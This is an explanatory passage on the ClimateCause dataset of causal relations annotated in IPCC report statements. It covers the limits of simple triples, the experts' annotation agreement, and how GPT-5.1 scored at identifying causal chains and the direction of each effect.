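In climate science, even a single sentence can contain more than a triple can express. Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *ClimateCause*, took 75 statements from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Two language experts found 874 causal relations in 63 of them, or about 14 per statement. Several kinds don't fit into a plain triple:

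- **Combined causes.** Nearly half of coastal wetlands have disappeared in the past century because of local human pressures, rising seas, warming and extreme weather together. Four separate triples would suggest that each cause could do this alone.
- **Causes inside other causes or effects.** "Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuel combustion and industrial processes" looks like one item, but it contains two causal links of its own.
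- **Places and confidence.** At 1.5°C of warming, the report projects heavier rain and more flooding with high confidence in most of Africa and Asia, but only medium confidence in Europe. A triple linking warming to floods omits both the place and the confidence.
- **Examples of a cause.** Ocean acidification and sea level rise are examples of "slow-onset processes". A graph that lists all three side by side makes them look like independent causes.

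ClimateCause stores this information in extra fields attached to each relation, much as the cardiovascular graph stores evidence and patient groups. This takes a lot of expert work. On a first set of 11 statements, the two experts agreed perfectly on which ones were causal, but their agreement on which words signalled the cause was worse than chance. Allein and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to vague instructions and unfamiliar technical terms. They revised the instructions, then had one expert label the remaining statements and the other check the labels.

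They then tested whether GPT-5.1 could tell which events belong to a causal chain of at least three events. The correct graph contains everything needed to answer this. With that graph in the prompt, the model averaged an F1 of 66%. With only the text and a list of events, it averaged 45%, not far above the 37% it would get by saying that every event belongs to a chain.

The graph clearly helped, but 66% is low for a task that requires only following links. GPT-5.1 sometimes named one or two events as a chain, even though the prompt defined a chain as having at least three. It was much better at identifying whether a cause and its effect move in the same or opposite directions, with an average F1 of about 87% from the pairs alone and 86% with the original statement. On these climate questions, the model had more trouble combining links than understanding each one.
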